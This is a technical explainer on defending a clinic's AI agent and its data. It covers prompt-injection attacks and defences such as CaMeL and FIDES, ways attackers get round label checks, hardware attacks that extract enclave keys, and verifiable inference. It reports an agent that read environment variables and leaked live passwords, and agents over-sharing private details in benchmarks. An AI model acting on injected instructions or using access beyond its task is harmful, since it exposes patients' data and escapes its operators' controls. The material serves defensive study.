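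Anthropic therefore tests its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques, making 100 attempts in each environment. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues went further in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adapting their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the combination of StruQ and the instruction hierarchy failed every time. The models in that study are older than Opus 5, so the exact rates are out of date. But a low rate against old attacks is weak evidence about new ones, and a clinic that relies only on the model is unprotected when a new attack works.

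### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

A safer approach is to assume that some injections will fool any model that reads them, and to keep that model from making decisions. In 2023, Willison proposed using two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives untrusted text. The reader processes that text and has no tools. An ordinary program passes data between them, and the planner refers to the data only by names such as `mail`.

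Separating the planner from the reader stops a hidden instruction from making the planner add a step, but it doesn't by itself prevent a leak, because the instruction can still corrupt what the reader produces. If the planner has decided to send the reader's text to the supplier, the reader can put the clinic's appointment list into that text, and the program will send it.

### The clinic's email in CaMeL

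CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds labels to the two models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, each value carries a record of its sources and of the people who may read it. The planner writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools and keeps track of the labels. For the nurse's request, the plan might be:

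```
1  address = find_supplier("Supplier A")
2  mail    = read_latest_email(sender=address)
3  visits  = read_appointments(week="next")
4  reply   = ask_reader("Answer the question about delivery. Pick a quiet time.", mail, visits)
5  send_email(to=address, body=reply)
```

| Line | What happens | Sources of the value | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter looks up the supplier's address | Clinic's supplier list | Staff, Supplier A |
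| 2 | It fetches the email, including the hidden line, and shows it to neither model yet | Supplier A | Staff, Supplier A |
| 3 | It fetches the appointments | Appointment list | Staff |
| 4 | The reader obeys the hidden line and copies the list into its reply | Supplier A, appointment list | Staff |
| 5 | The interpreter checks the message before sending it and refuses | | |

The labels in line 4 follow from a simple rule. Anything made from several values keeps all their sources, and only people who may read every one of those values may read the result:

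readers(`reply`) = readers(`mail`) ∩ readers(`visits`) = {staff, Supplier A} ∩ {staff} = {staff}

Before line 5 runs, a policy written by the clinic's programmers compares the recipients with this set:

allow(send) ⇔ recipients ⊆ readers(`reply`)

Supplier A is not in {staff}, so the interpreter blocks the message. It does not need to detect that the hidden line is an attack or that the reply contains a list. The attacker could not change the label by rewording the line. The line also could not redirect the reply to a stranger, because the address comes from the clinic's records in line 1.

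The same rule also blocks a legitimate reply such as "Tuesday at 14:00". The time depends on the appointments, so its readers are {staff}, and the interpreter can't determine that a single time is harmless. The clinic could let the nurse read such a message and release it. CaMeL also has trouble with requests like "do what the supplier asks in this email", because the planner must write the plan before anyone has read the email.

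Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which Shi and colleagues also used for Progent. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner adjust its plan as it goes. Each value has one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists its permitted readers. Data that combines trusted and untrusted values counts as untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only the name. The planner may open the variable, but everything it decides from then on counts as untrusted.

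Two basic rules then govern the tools:

- An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if the decision to take it and all its inputs are trusted.
- A message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents.

A tool can require either rule or both. The clinic should require the second rule for email, because a reply to a supplier will often depend on the supplier's untrusted text.

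FIDES also has a way to release the harmless reply about Tuesday. The planner can restrict the reader's answer to a fixed set of choices, such as ten half-days from Monday morning to Friday afternoon. One choice among ten carries at most

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits

of information, far too little for an appointment list. The clinic could write a policy that lets such small answers go to suppliers. The hidden line might still make the reader choose a busy morning, which would be annoying but would not reveal the list. A patient attacker could collect 3.3 bits from each of many replies, so the clinic should also limit how many replies the agent sends.

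Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, pairing each task with the attacks for its environment. There were 36 attacks across all environments. They used GPT-4o and left out the feature for fixed choices. The table gives successful injections and the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
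|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A tool filter, the best heuristic defence in the comparison, still let 20 injections through. FIDES without its checks let through 21, so the security comes from the checks rather than from hiding text. The zero counts for FIDES with checks depend partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against this version, but Costa and colleagues removed them after inspecting them. The kinds of case they removed include messages that the policy allowed and altered text that broke no rule.

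Averaged over the four environments, task completion fell from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of these failures are intentional, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent. Others came from GPT-4o mixing up the variables. With the reasoning model o1, completion in the travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the drop should be smaller with newer models.

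### Fewer requests for human approval

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons are unfair to label checks. An ordinary agent in a real product asks a person before every action with consequences. The studies ignored those requests when measuring the ordinary agent, but counted a secured agent as failing whenever it would have had to ask. In Kolluri and colleagues' test on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks without asking anyone, and FIDES finished 50.1%.

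The paper's own system, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It gives the planner the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text once instead of approving each later action. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user answers one question instead of ten.

On WASP, a test with simulated versions of Reddit and the coding site GitLab, injected text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. Prudentia reduced this to none of 84 cases without asking for any approvals. But the user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text to decide what to do, whereas the clinic's agent often does.

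If a nurse vouches for the supplier's email without noticing the white text, the hidden instruction becomes trusted too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person will catch malicious requests, but most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts let dangerous commands through. The approval screen should therefore show the message's source and its full plain text, including anything invisible in the original.

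### Newer ways to track data

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before CaMeL runs a plan at all. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and searches all the paths for one that breaks a rule. For the clinic, a rule might be

Always(send appointment data ⇒ nurse has approved)

If the search finds a path on which the agent emails appointment data without approval, it returns that path to the planner, which can add the missing approval step. This avoids the time and cost of running a plan that would fail on its last line. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it has to simplify loops. CaMeL still has to check conditions that depend on the actual readers during the run.

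*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses labels to help decide which calls need human approval. It rates sending email at 5 for severity and running system commands at 8. Normally only calls rated 8 or more go to a person, but the threshold drops to 3 after the agent has read untrusted text. The clinic's agent could therefore send email without approval until it opened a supplier's message. In the paper's simulation, 40% of harmless sessions involve untrusted text, so the lower threshold would often apply to harmless work and add to the nurses' fatigue.

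| System | What the planner can see | When the check runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The user's request | At each tool call | The plan can't depend on what the agent reads |
| FIDES | Trusted data, and untrusted text if it opens it | At each tool call | Opening untrusted text restricts later actions |
| Prudentia | The same, plus the labels and rules | At each tool call | A user may vouch for hostile text |
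| CaMeLoT | The user's request | Before the plan starts, then at each call | Rejects some safe plans |

Other systems differ in how closely they follow the data. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced a tool's sensitive inputs, while NeuroTaint tries to follow that influence through the model itself. FlowSeal, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks data only at the level of whole tool calls, which takes less work.

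An attacker who adapts to these systems has to look for what the labels miss. Wrong labels are an obvious target. If the clinic marks all email from known suppliers as trusted, a criminal who takes over a supplier's account will be trusted too. CaMeL and FIDES also rely on tools that aren't malicious, so they would not have stopped the postmark-mcp package from copying every email to its publisher. FIDES tracks the contents of messages but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent writes to a supplier only when a certain patient has an appointment, the email's arrival reveals the appointment, whatever its text.

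### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also reveal private data by being careless. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share) and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files. At the clinic, the agent might tell a supplier that a patient's operation has moved when it only needs to ask for delivery on Thursday instead of Tuesday.

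The clinic needs a standard for what such a message may contain. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offered one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). In her view, privacy means that information flows as people expect in the setting where they shared it, not that it stays secret. Describing a flow means naming the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is passed on.

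A patient who describes a wound to a nurse expects the nurse to tell the doctor, in confidence and for treatment. If the agent passes the same information to a supplier, it breaks the clinic's norms because the recipient and the conditions have changed. A label that lists permitted readers covers only some of these norms. For example, a doctor may be allowed to read a patient's whole file, so a label check would let the agent mention the patient's psychiatric history in a message to that doctor about missing dressings. Including the history would still be inappropriate, because the doctor doesn't need it to deal with the dressings.

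AgentDAM, a benchmark by Zharmagambetov, Guo and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents over-share private information. In each of its 246 tasks on simulated shopping, forum and coding sites, the agent receives both the information it needs and private details it doesn't, and the test checks whether it types those details into the site. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models all did so in some tasks. Instructions that explained the privacy rule reduced the leaks.

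Watching a model carry out tasks is a better test of whether it protects privacy than asking it questions. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues found that models were better at answering questions about whether a disclosure was appropriate than at avoiding inappropriate disclosures during a task. Even when told to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in 39%. Both models are more than two years old, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. Training models to consider which details a task calls for also helps. Lan, Inan and colleagues did this with about 700 invented examples in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

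The clinic can prevent some leaks without relying on the model. To change a delivery, a supplier needs the order number, the new date and the place. If the agent has to use a form with only those three fields, and the software checks the format of each, the agent has nowhere to put the reason for a patient's visit.

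## Using sensitive data on computers run by someone else

A form with three fields can keep a patient's diagnosis from a supplier, but not from the company that runs the agent's model. Suppose the clinic wants to forecast its use of dressings from nurses' notes on healing wounds, but its own computers can't run a large enough model, so it rents one from a cloud provider. TLS encrypts the notes in transit, but the provider's server has to decrypt them because an ordinary model works on readable text. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, can then copy them.

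The clinic wants to know whether the operator of that computer can read the patients' data, and whether the model it is paying for produced the answer. These are separate problems, because a provider could run the promised model but keep a copy of every note, or secretly use a cheaper model even though it can't read the notes. Differential privacy helps with neither, because it protects records used in training, not the text of a request.

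### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave is a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Engineers also call it a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Early enclaves held one small program, but those in today's data centres usually hold a whole virtual machine, and some NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the model's calculations. The clinic would use one like this:

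1. **Measured start-up.** The machine hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running total, *mᵢ* = H(*mᵢ*₋₁, H(componentᵢ)). Changing any component, or the order in which they start, changes the final value, which engineers call the measurement.
2. **Encrypted memory.** The processor encrypts everything the enclave writes to the memory chips, with a key that stays inside the processor. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.
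3. **Attestation report.** The enclave creates a key pair. The hardware then signs a report with the measurement, a hash of the enclave's public key and a nonce that the clinic has just sent.
4. **The client's check.** The clinic's software verifies the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the chip's manufacturer. It also checks the nonce and looks for the measurement in its list of acceptable versions.
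5. **Release of the data key.** If everything matches, the clinic encrypts its notes with a data key, encrypts that key with the enclave's public key, and sends both.

The report has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the operator could forward a genuine enclave's report with the operator's own key, and read everything the clinic sent. The hardware signs the report, so unlike SPIRE's checks on running programs, it doesn't depend on a trustworthy operating system.

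A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does, so someone has to check that separately. If the measured program copies every prompt to an unprotected log, the attestation will still be valid and the data will leak.

### What outsiders can inspect in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for a phone or laptop. Each original server contains a Secure Enclave, a separate processor that checks the software during start-up and provides the attestation, according to a passage of Apple's security guide reproduced by ConductAtlas. Apple explained in a text reposted by ComputerBase that the user's device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. To give one user's data to a special version of the software, Apple would have to list that version in that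 log, where researchers could find it.

In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026), Apple announced that its Private Cloud Compute service would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's requirements stay the same. A server must keep nothing after it has answered, staff must have no special access to it while it runs, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two makers, so one stolen signing key should not be enough to fake it.

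Outsiders can inspect much of this. Apple promises to publish every binary (the form of a program that a computer runs) and to let researchers examine live servers in a research mode through its bounty programme. For the original service, it released a virtual test environment and the source code of some components, including those that create and check attestations. AppleInsider reports rewards starting at $50,000 for flaws in the new categories. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), a report involving the accountants Ernst & Young, covers the controls in the year to April 2026 over how Apple sets up PCC servers.

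Binaries are harder to understand than source code. Apple also decides which versions its devices trust, so researchers could expose a bad release but not block it. Apple said the Google version would reach its full protections only gradually during a summer preview.

The clinic can't run its own agent software on PCC, because Apple controls what runs there. It can still use PCC as a standard when comparing other providers, many of which offer much less. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes and signs the firmware that starts its ordinary confidential virtual machines, but doesn't publish its source code. A customer can confirm that Google intended to run this firmware but can't tell what it does. The post comes from an employee of Ritual, a company that builds on enclaves.

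Anthropic is researching a similar service for Claude to protect users' data and the model's weights. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes encrypting data so that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read it. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the underlying report, from June 2025, describes itself as "just a sketch".

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

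In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD enclaves. In all three, the attacker needs physical access to a server to place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Equipment | Memory | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (late September) | Under €50 | DDR4 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
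| WireTap (30 September) | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | An Intel attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail (28 October) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | An Intel attestation key, in about 15 minutes, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |

WireTap and TEE.fail work because the memory encryption is deterministic. If an enclave writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears both times. An observer can't decrypt it, but can recognise repetitions and match them to known values, which is enough to work out a secret key while the enclave uses it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, call this a step back from Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers. Intel accepted the weaker encryption to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Battering RAM instead uses an interposer that behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to places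 the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025).

Reading one server's memory exposes the data on that server. A stolen attestation key does more damage, because its holder can sign false reports for other computers. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection, partly by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different machine. A dishonest provider could therefore buy one server, extract its key, and use it to pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave, even if the clinic ran all its checks.

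The chip makers do not regard these attacks as flaws to repair. Intel (2025) said its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with physical access and that it would not issue a CVE, the usual public record of a vulnerability. It recommended an integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeated its position for the DDR5 attack in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says no update can change the memory encryption of existing processors.

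How much this matters to the clinic depends on who can open the server. A large data centre has guards, cameras and biometric locks, so an outsider is unlikely to get in. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names maintenance staff and government surveillance as more plausible threats. The post on physical integrity quotes Dionna Glaze, an engineer who worked on confidential computing at Google and then moved to Apple, as saying that the technology is meant to make forced disclosure "technically too expensive". On that view, the clinic still has to trust some people at the provider, though fewer than it would without an enclave.

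The most promising remedy is to establish whose machine signed the report. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a July draft from Intel, defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. If the clinic accepted only machines that its cloud provider had endorsed, a key from a server in somebody's basement would be useless. The first version of Intel's software, announced by the forum moderator Benny_Intel, extracts the machines' identity numbers, which is only the first step towards signed endorsements. Endorsements can't stop an attack by the owner's own staff.

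### Homomorphic encryption

The clinic could avoid trusting the hardware by never letting the server see readable data. With homomorphic encryption, the server calculates directly on ciphertexts. For any numbers *a* and *b*, it can perform operations ⊕ and ⊗ such that

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊕ Enc(*b*)) = *a* + *b*

Dec(Enc(*a*) ⊗ Enc(*b*)) = *a* × *b*

Only the clinic has the decryption key. Most of a language model's computation is addition and multiplication, and polynomials can approximate the rest. CKKS, the usual scheme for this purpose, gives slightly inexact results and allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. After that, the server must refresh the ciphertext, without decrypting it, using a slow operation called bootstrapping.

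Bootstrapping accounts for most of the delay. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, measured 0.368 seconds for each bootstrap on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Each token generated by GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, needed 1,072 of them:

1,072 × 0.368 s ≈ 395 s

The whole step took 544 seconds, after 4,630 seconds to process the prompt. The system's server selects each token without learning which one it selected, so the client can go offline until the answer is ready. Earlier systems send encrypted scores to the client after each token, and the client decrypts them, picks the next token and encrypts it.

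Reading an encrypted prompt is faster than writing an encrypted answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens with Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in 85.3 seconds on one GPU and 21.6 seconds on eight. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token for generating text with the same model on a GPU, so an answer of 200 tokens would take about five and a half hours.

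The clinic could wait overnight for a forecast, but it could also run a model with 8 billion parameters on a good desktop computer. Homomorphic encryption is currently practical mainly for models that the clinic could run itself, so it makes sense only when the provider won't share the weights.

It also assumes that the server follows the procedure, because the ciphertext doesn't show whether the server used the promised model. CKKS adds another risk, since an attacker who sees enough decrypted results may be able to recover the key. Kanpak and Unat's client avoids this by never returning a decrypted result to the server. An agent that quotes its answers in later, unencrypted requests to the same provider would break that condition.

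### Splitting the data between two companies

In multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the data that looks random on its own. Suppose the clinic wants to hide the number 37 and all parties calculate modulo 1,000. It sends 812 to one company and 225 to another, which add up to 1,037, or 37 modulo 1,000. To multiply the hidden number by a model weight of 3, the companies each multiply their share by 3, which gives 436 for the first and 675 for the second. These add up to 1,111, or 111 modulo 1,000, which is 3 × 37.

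The companies can add hidden numbers and multiply them by known weights without communicating. Other operations, such as comparing two hidden numbers, require the companies to exchange masked values and use up random numbers prepared in advance. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) introduced a uniform way to handle these operations that made BERT and GPT-style models run 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as with the best earlier system of this kind.

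The privacy guarantee fails if the two companies compare their shares. *Beyond Latency* (2026) points out that independence is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place or belong to one provider. It therefore treats distant sites, with a round trip of 70 milliseconds, as the normal case. A calculation with 1,000 exchanges in sequence would spend 70 seconds waiting for messages. Using companies in different countries makes collusion less likely but slows the service.

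A faster method hides data only during the largest calculations. For a matrix of model weights *M* and a private vector *x*, the client adds a random mask *r*, and the server returns *M*(*x* + *r*). The client then subtracts *Mr*:

*M*(*x* + *r*) − *Mr* = *Mx*

Computing *Mr* would normally take as much work as computing *Mx*, which would defeat the purpose. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses masks with a special structure that lets the client remove them with little computation. In the paper's test with a 72-billion-parameter model, the trusted GPU spent 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the masks.

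That GPU was connected directly to the untrusted one. Each matrix requires its own exchange, and a 32-billion-parameter model in the same study needs 257 exchanges per token. Over an internet connection with a 10-millisecond round trip, the clinic would wait at least 2.6 seconds for each token. The method also needs public weights, and it is better suited to a data centre where a small enclave passes most of its work to ordinary GPUs.

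### Attesting to the model

Encryption does not prove that the provider used the model it advertised. The provider could save money by running a cheaper model, or a version with its numbers rounded more coarsely, and the clinic would have difficulty noticing from a single forecast.

An enclave can provide evidence both that data stays private and that a particular model is running. If the measured software hashes the weights when it loads them, as with signed model files, it can include that hash in the attestation report. The provider of a secret model can publish the hash without the weights. This adds little delay, but it depends on the same hardware keys that TEE.fail extracted, so a provider with a stolen key could forge a report for any model.

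### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on any chip's key. The provider first publishes a commitment *C*, a short value that fixes the weights *W*. For a prompt *x*, a random seed *r* and an answer *y*, it then proves that it knows weights *W* that match *C* and satisfy

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *F* is the model's calculation. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

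A client can check a huge calculation without repeating it, as a simple test for matrix multiplication shows. Suppose a server returns *D* as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*. The client picks a random row vector *v* and compares (*vA*)*B* with *vD*. This takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of the usual *n*³. If *D* is wrong and the client works modulo a prime near 2 billion, the test misses the error with a probability of at most about one in 2 billion. Proof systems use more elaborate methods, but they also reduce many claims to a few random checks.

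Proofs have become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, on a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Solberg's *Sable* proved a calculation over 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token.

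| System | Parameters | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | One pass through the model | 388 s | 2.4 s | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | The next token after 1,024 others | 58.8 s | About 21 s | Yes |

These times are for different tasks, so the table is not a ranking. FlashProve is faster in batches of 24, where Solberg reports about 111 tokens per second, which is roughly 9 seconds for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

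Older estimates of proving time can mislead. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. That estimate comes from multiplying the time for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model by 2,000, although a single pass can cover many tokens. In Solberg's own comparison, adjusted for model size and number of tokens, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, which is a large gain but much smaller than the drop from 18 days to 92.5 seconds suggests.

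A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 MiB. Because it is not zero-knowledge, Solberg recommends it for models with public weights. He estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a secret model.

The proofs also concern a slightly different model from the one the developer released. Ordinary models use fractions, which computers round in varying ways, so Sable and FlashProve both convert the model to whole numbers. With the 32-billion-parameter model, Sable's version picked the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's matched the original in 93.2% and 90.6% of positions on two sets of text. A different token is often just as good, and with two newer models Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests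 of knowledge and mathematics. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs that allow for ordinary rounding, so that a provider would not have to change how it runs its model. One of these 8 MiB proofs takes 10.1 milliseconds to check.

A buyer should also ask how much of the answer a proof covers. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, and the system accepts a reply the provider has cut short. Sable checks every token, the random choices and where the model stopped.

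Anyone can check the commitment to a public model by recomputing it from the model's weights. If the weights are secret, the clinic can use the commitment to confirm that the provider used the same model as yesterday, but not that this model is the one the provider advertises. An auditor with access to the weights would have to confirm that.

None of these proofs hides the notes from the provider, despite the name "zero-knowledge". For example, *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately so that several processors can share the work, and its prover needs the prompt as well as the weights.

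If the weights are public, the clinic can do much of the checking itself. In another mode of Merbaum and colleagues' system, the server sends the result of every matrix multiplication, and the client tests these results and carries out the small steps in between. The test applies an error-correcting code, which spreads even one wrong number over about half of the coded positions, so checking 40 random positions would miss the error with a probability of about one in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰). An ordinary laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a small GPU received 24 to 33. The server does almost no extra work, but the prompt is visible to it.

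### Re-running a sample of requests

The clinic, or an auditor, can also repeat some requests on a trusted computer and compare the answers. If the provider substitutes another model for a share *f* of requests and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of including at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If the provider cheats on 5% of requests (*f* = 5%) and 60 requests are checked (*k* = 60), the chance of catching at least one instance is about 95%. If it cheats on only one request in 1,000, the chance falls to about 6%. Sampling can therefore expose a provider that routinely cheats to save money, but it will probably miss one that tampers with a single patient's case.

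The comparison is difficult because an honest provider may give two different answers to the same request. Models often choose their words partly at random, but the provider and auditor can use the same random seed to deal with this. Rounding causes a subtler problem, because the order in which numbers are added can change the result. On a computer that keeps four digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000 because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001. A GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on which other customers' requests it is processing at the same time. *LLM-42* (2026) traces differing outputs to this effect and describes a way to make selected requests repeatable by checking tokens after generation and going back if they differ.

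*Vosti* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The model's scores for every possible next token must repeat exactly, to the last bit, however busy the server is. The system achieves this at a speed comparable to ordinary software when most of the work is generating text. Exact repetition lets an auditor treat even one differing bit as evidence that something has changed, instead of having to tolerate small differences among which a provider could hide a small change.

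*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals those along one path through the model. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check takes 12.4, but the check may miss errors outside that path.

Re-running the model requires its weights, so if the model is secret, only the provider or an auditor it trusts can do it. The auditor would also see the patients' notes. To avoid this, the clinic could mix invented notes in with the real ones and have only the invented ones re-run, as long as the provider can't tell them apart.

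### The right model can still give a wrong answer

At most, all these methods show that a certain model calculated a certain answer from a certain input, not that the answer is correct or safe. If the model misreads a note and forecasts 50 boxes of dressings instead of five, the proof will still be valid, because the model did produce that number. The proof will also be valid if a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction, since the email is part of the input. A poisoned model that downloads an attacker's script would also pass if it is the model the provider committed to. The clinic therefore still needs its spending limit, its checks on tool calls and a nurse who reviews unusual orders.

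The safest way to make the forecast is to run a smaller model at the clinic or send the cloud model only daily counts. If the clinic needs the large model to read the notes themselves, an enclave at a provider with good physical security is the only option in the table that protects the notes at a practical speed. Re-running invented notes would add a check on the model that takes little computing.

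| Main threat | Method | Extra cost | Delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any outsider reads the notes | A smaller model at the clinic | The clinic's own hardware | Little | Weaker answers |
| The provider's staff or a remote intruder reads them | Enclave with published software | Low | Low | Physical attacks, faults in the software |
| An operator with physical access reads them | Homomorphic encryption | Very high | Up to 100 s per token with 8 billion parameters | The server may use another model |
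| A single operator reads them | Multi-party computation | Two companies and heavy network traffic | High between distant sites | The companies may collude |
| The provider swaps a public model | Checks on the client's computer | Almost none for the server | 7 to 33 tokens per second with Llama 4 | The provider reads the notes |
| The provider swaps a secret model | Zero-knowledge proof | High | About a minute for one token with FlashProve, less in batches | The provider reads the notes |
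| The provider routinely swaps models | Re-running a sample | Grows with the sample | The clinic finds out afterwards | Rare or targeted swaps |

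## Authenticating robots and limiting what they record

Once the clinic's need for dressings has been forecast, a robot has to carry the box from the storeroom to ward 3. The robot's controller holds a token that allows one delivery before 14:00. The robot has to confirm that a command comes from that controller, and the controller has to confirm that it is communicating with the clinic's robot and not another device, such as a laptop in the car park.

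### What a body changes

Servers usually sit in locked rooms, but a hospital delivery robot works among patients and visitors. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies on humanoid robot security, calls such machines "perimeter-less assets" because people can walk up to them. Someone alone with the robot for ten minutes could plug in a cable, replace a part or wheel the robot away.

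Commands to robots also go out of date quickly. A supplier's price is still useful if it arrives two seconds late, but a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, so a late "turn left" can send it into a door frame.

Withdrawing access is also riskier for a robot than for a software agent. If the clinic cuts off its agent's mailbox, at worst an email goes unanswered, but a robot cut off during a delivery may stop in a fire door. Feng and colleagues note that physical actions are typically irreversible, so a robot needs ways to recover from failures as well as prevent them. No single action is always safe. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misjudged its situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian along the street.

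The robot's cameras record people who never agreed to it. Unlike a supplier who chooses to write to the clinic's agent, a patient in the corridor can't choose whether to be recorded.

### From a key in a chip to a running robot

The robot's identity begins at the factory and depends on several steps:

1. A security chip in the robot creates a key pair. The private key never leaves the chip. The maker signs a certificate that ties the public key to the robot's serial number.
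2. When the robot starts, a small program built permanently into the processor checks the maker's signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the one after it. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The clinic enrols the robot. The robot proves its origin with the maker's certificate, and the clinic's own certificate authority issues it a second certificate, for example for `delivery-robot-2`. A technician has to press a button under the robot's cover during this step, so that a stranger with a phone can't claim the robot first.
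4. The controller and the robot connect with mutual TLS.
5. The robot installs an update only if the maker signed it and its version number is higher than the installed one. Without the second condition, an attacker could bring back an old version that has a known flaw but a valid signature.

Secure boot is stricter than the measured start-up of an enclave, which only records what ran. A robot needs both secure boot and the security chip. Without secure boot, an intruder could install different software and have the chip sign messages for it. If the key were kept in the robot's storage instead of the chip, a thief could copy it and pose as the robot from elsewhere. Neither secure boot nor the chip protects against a flaw in the maker's own signed software.

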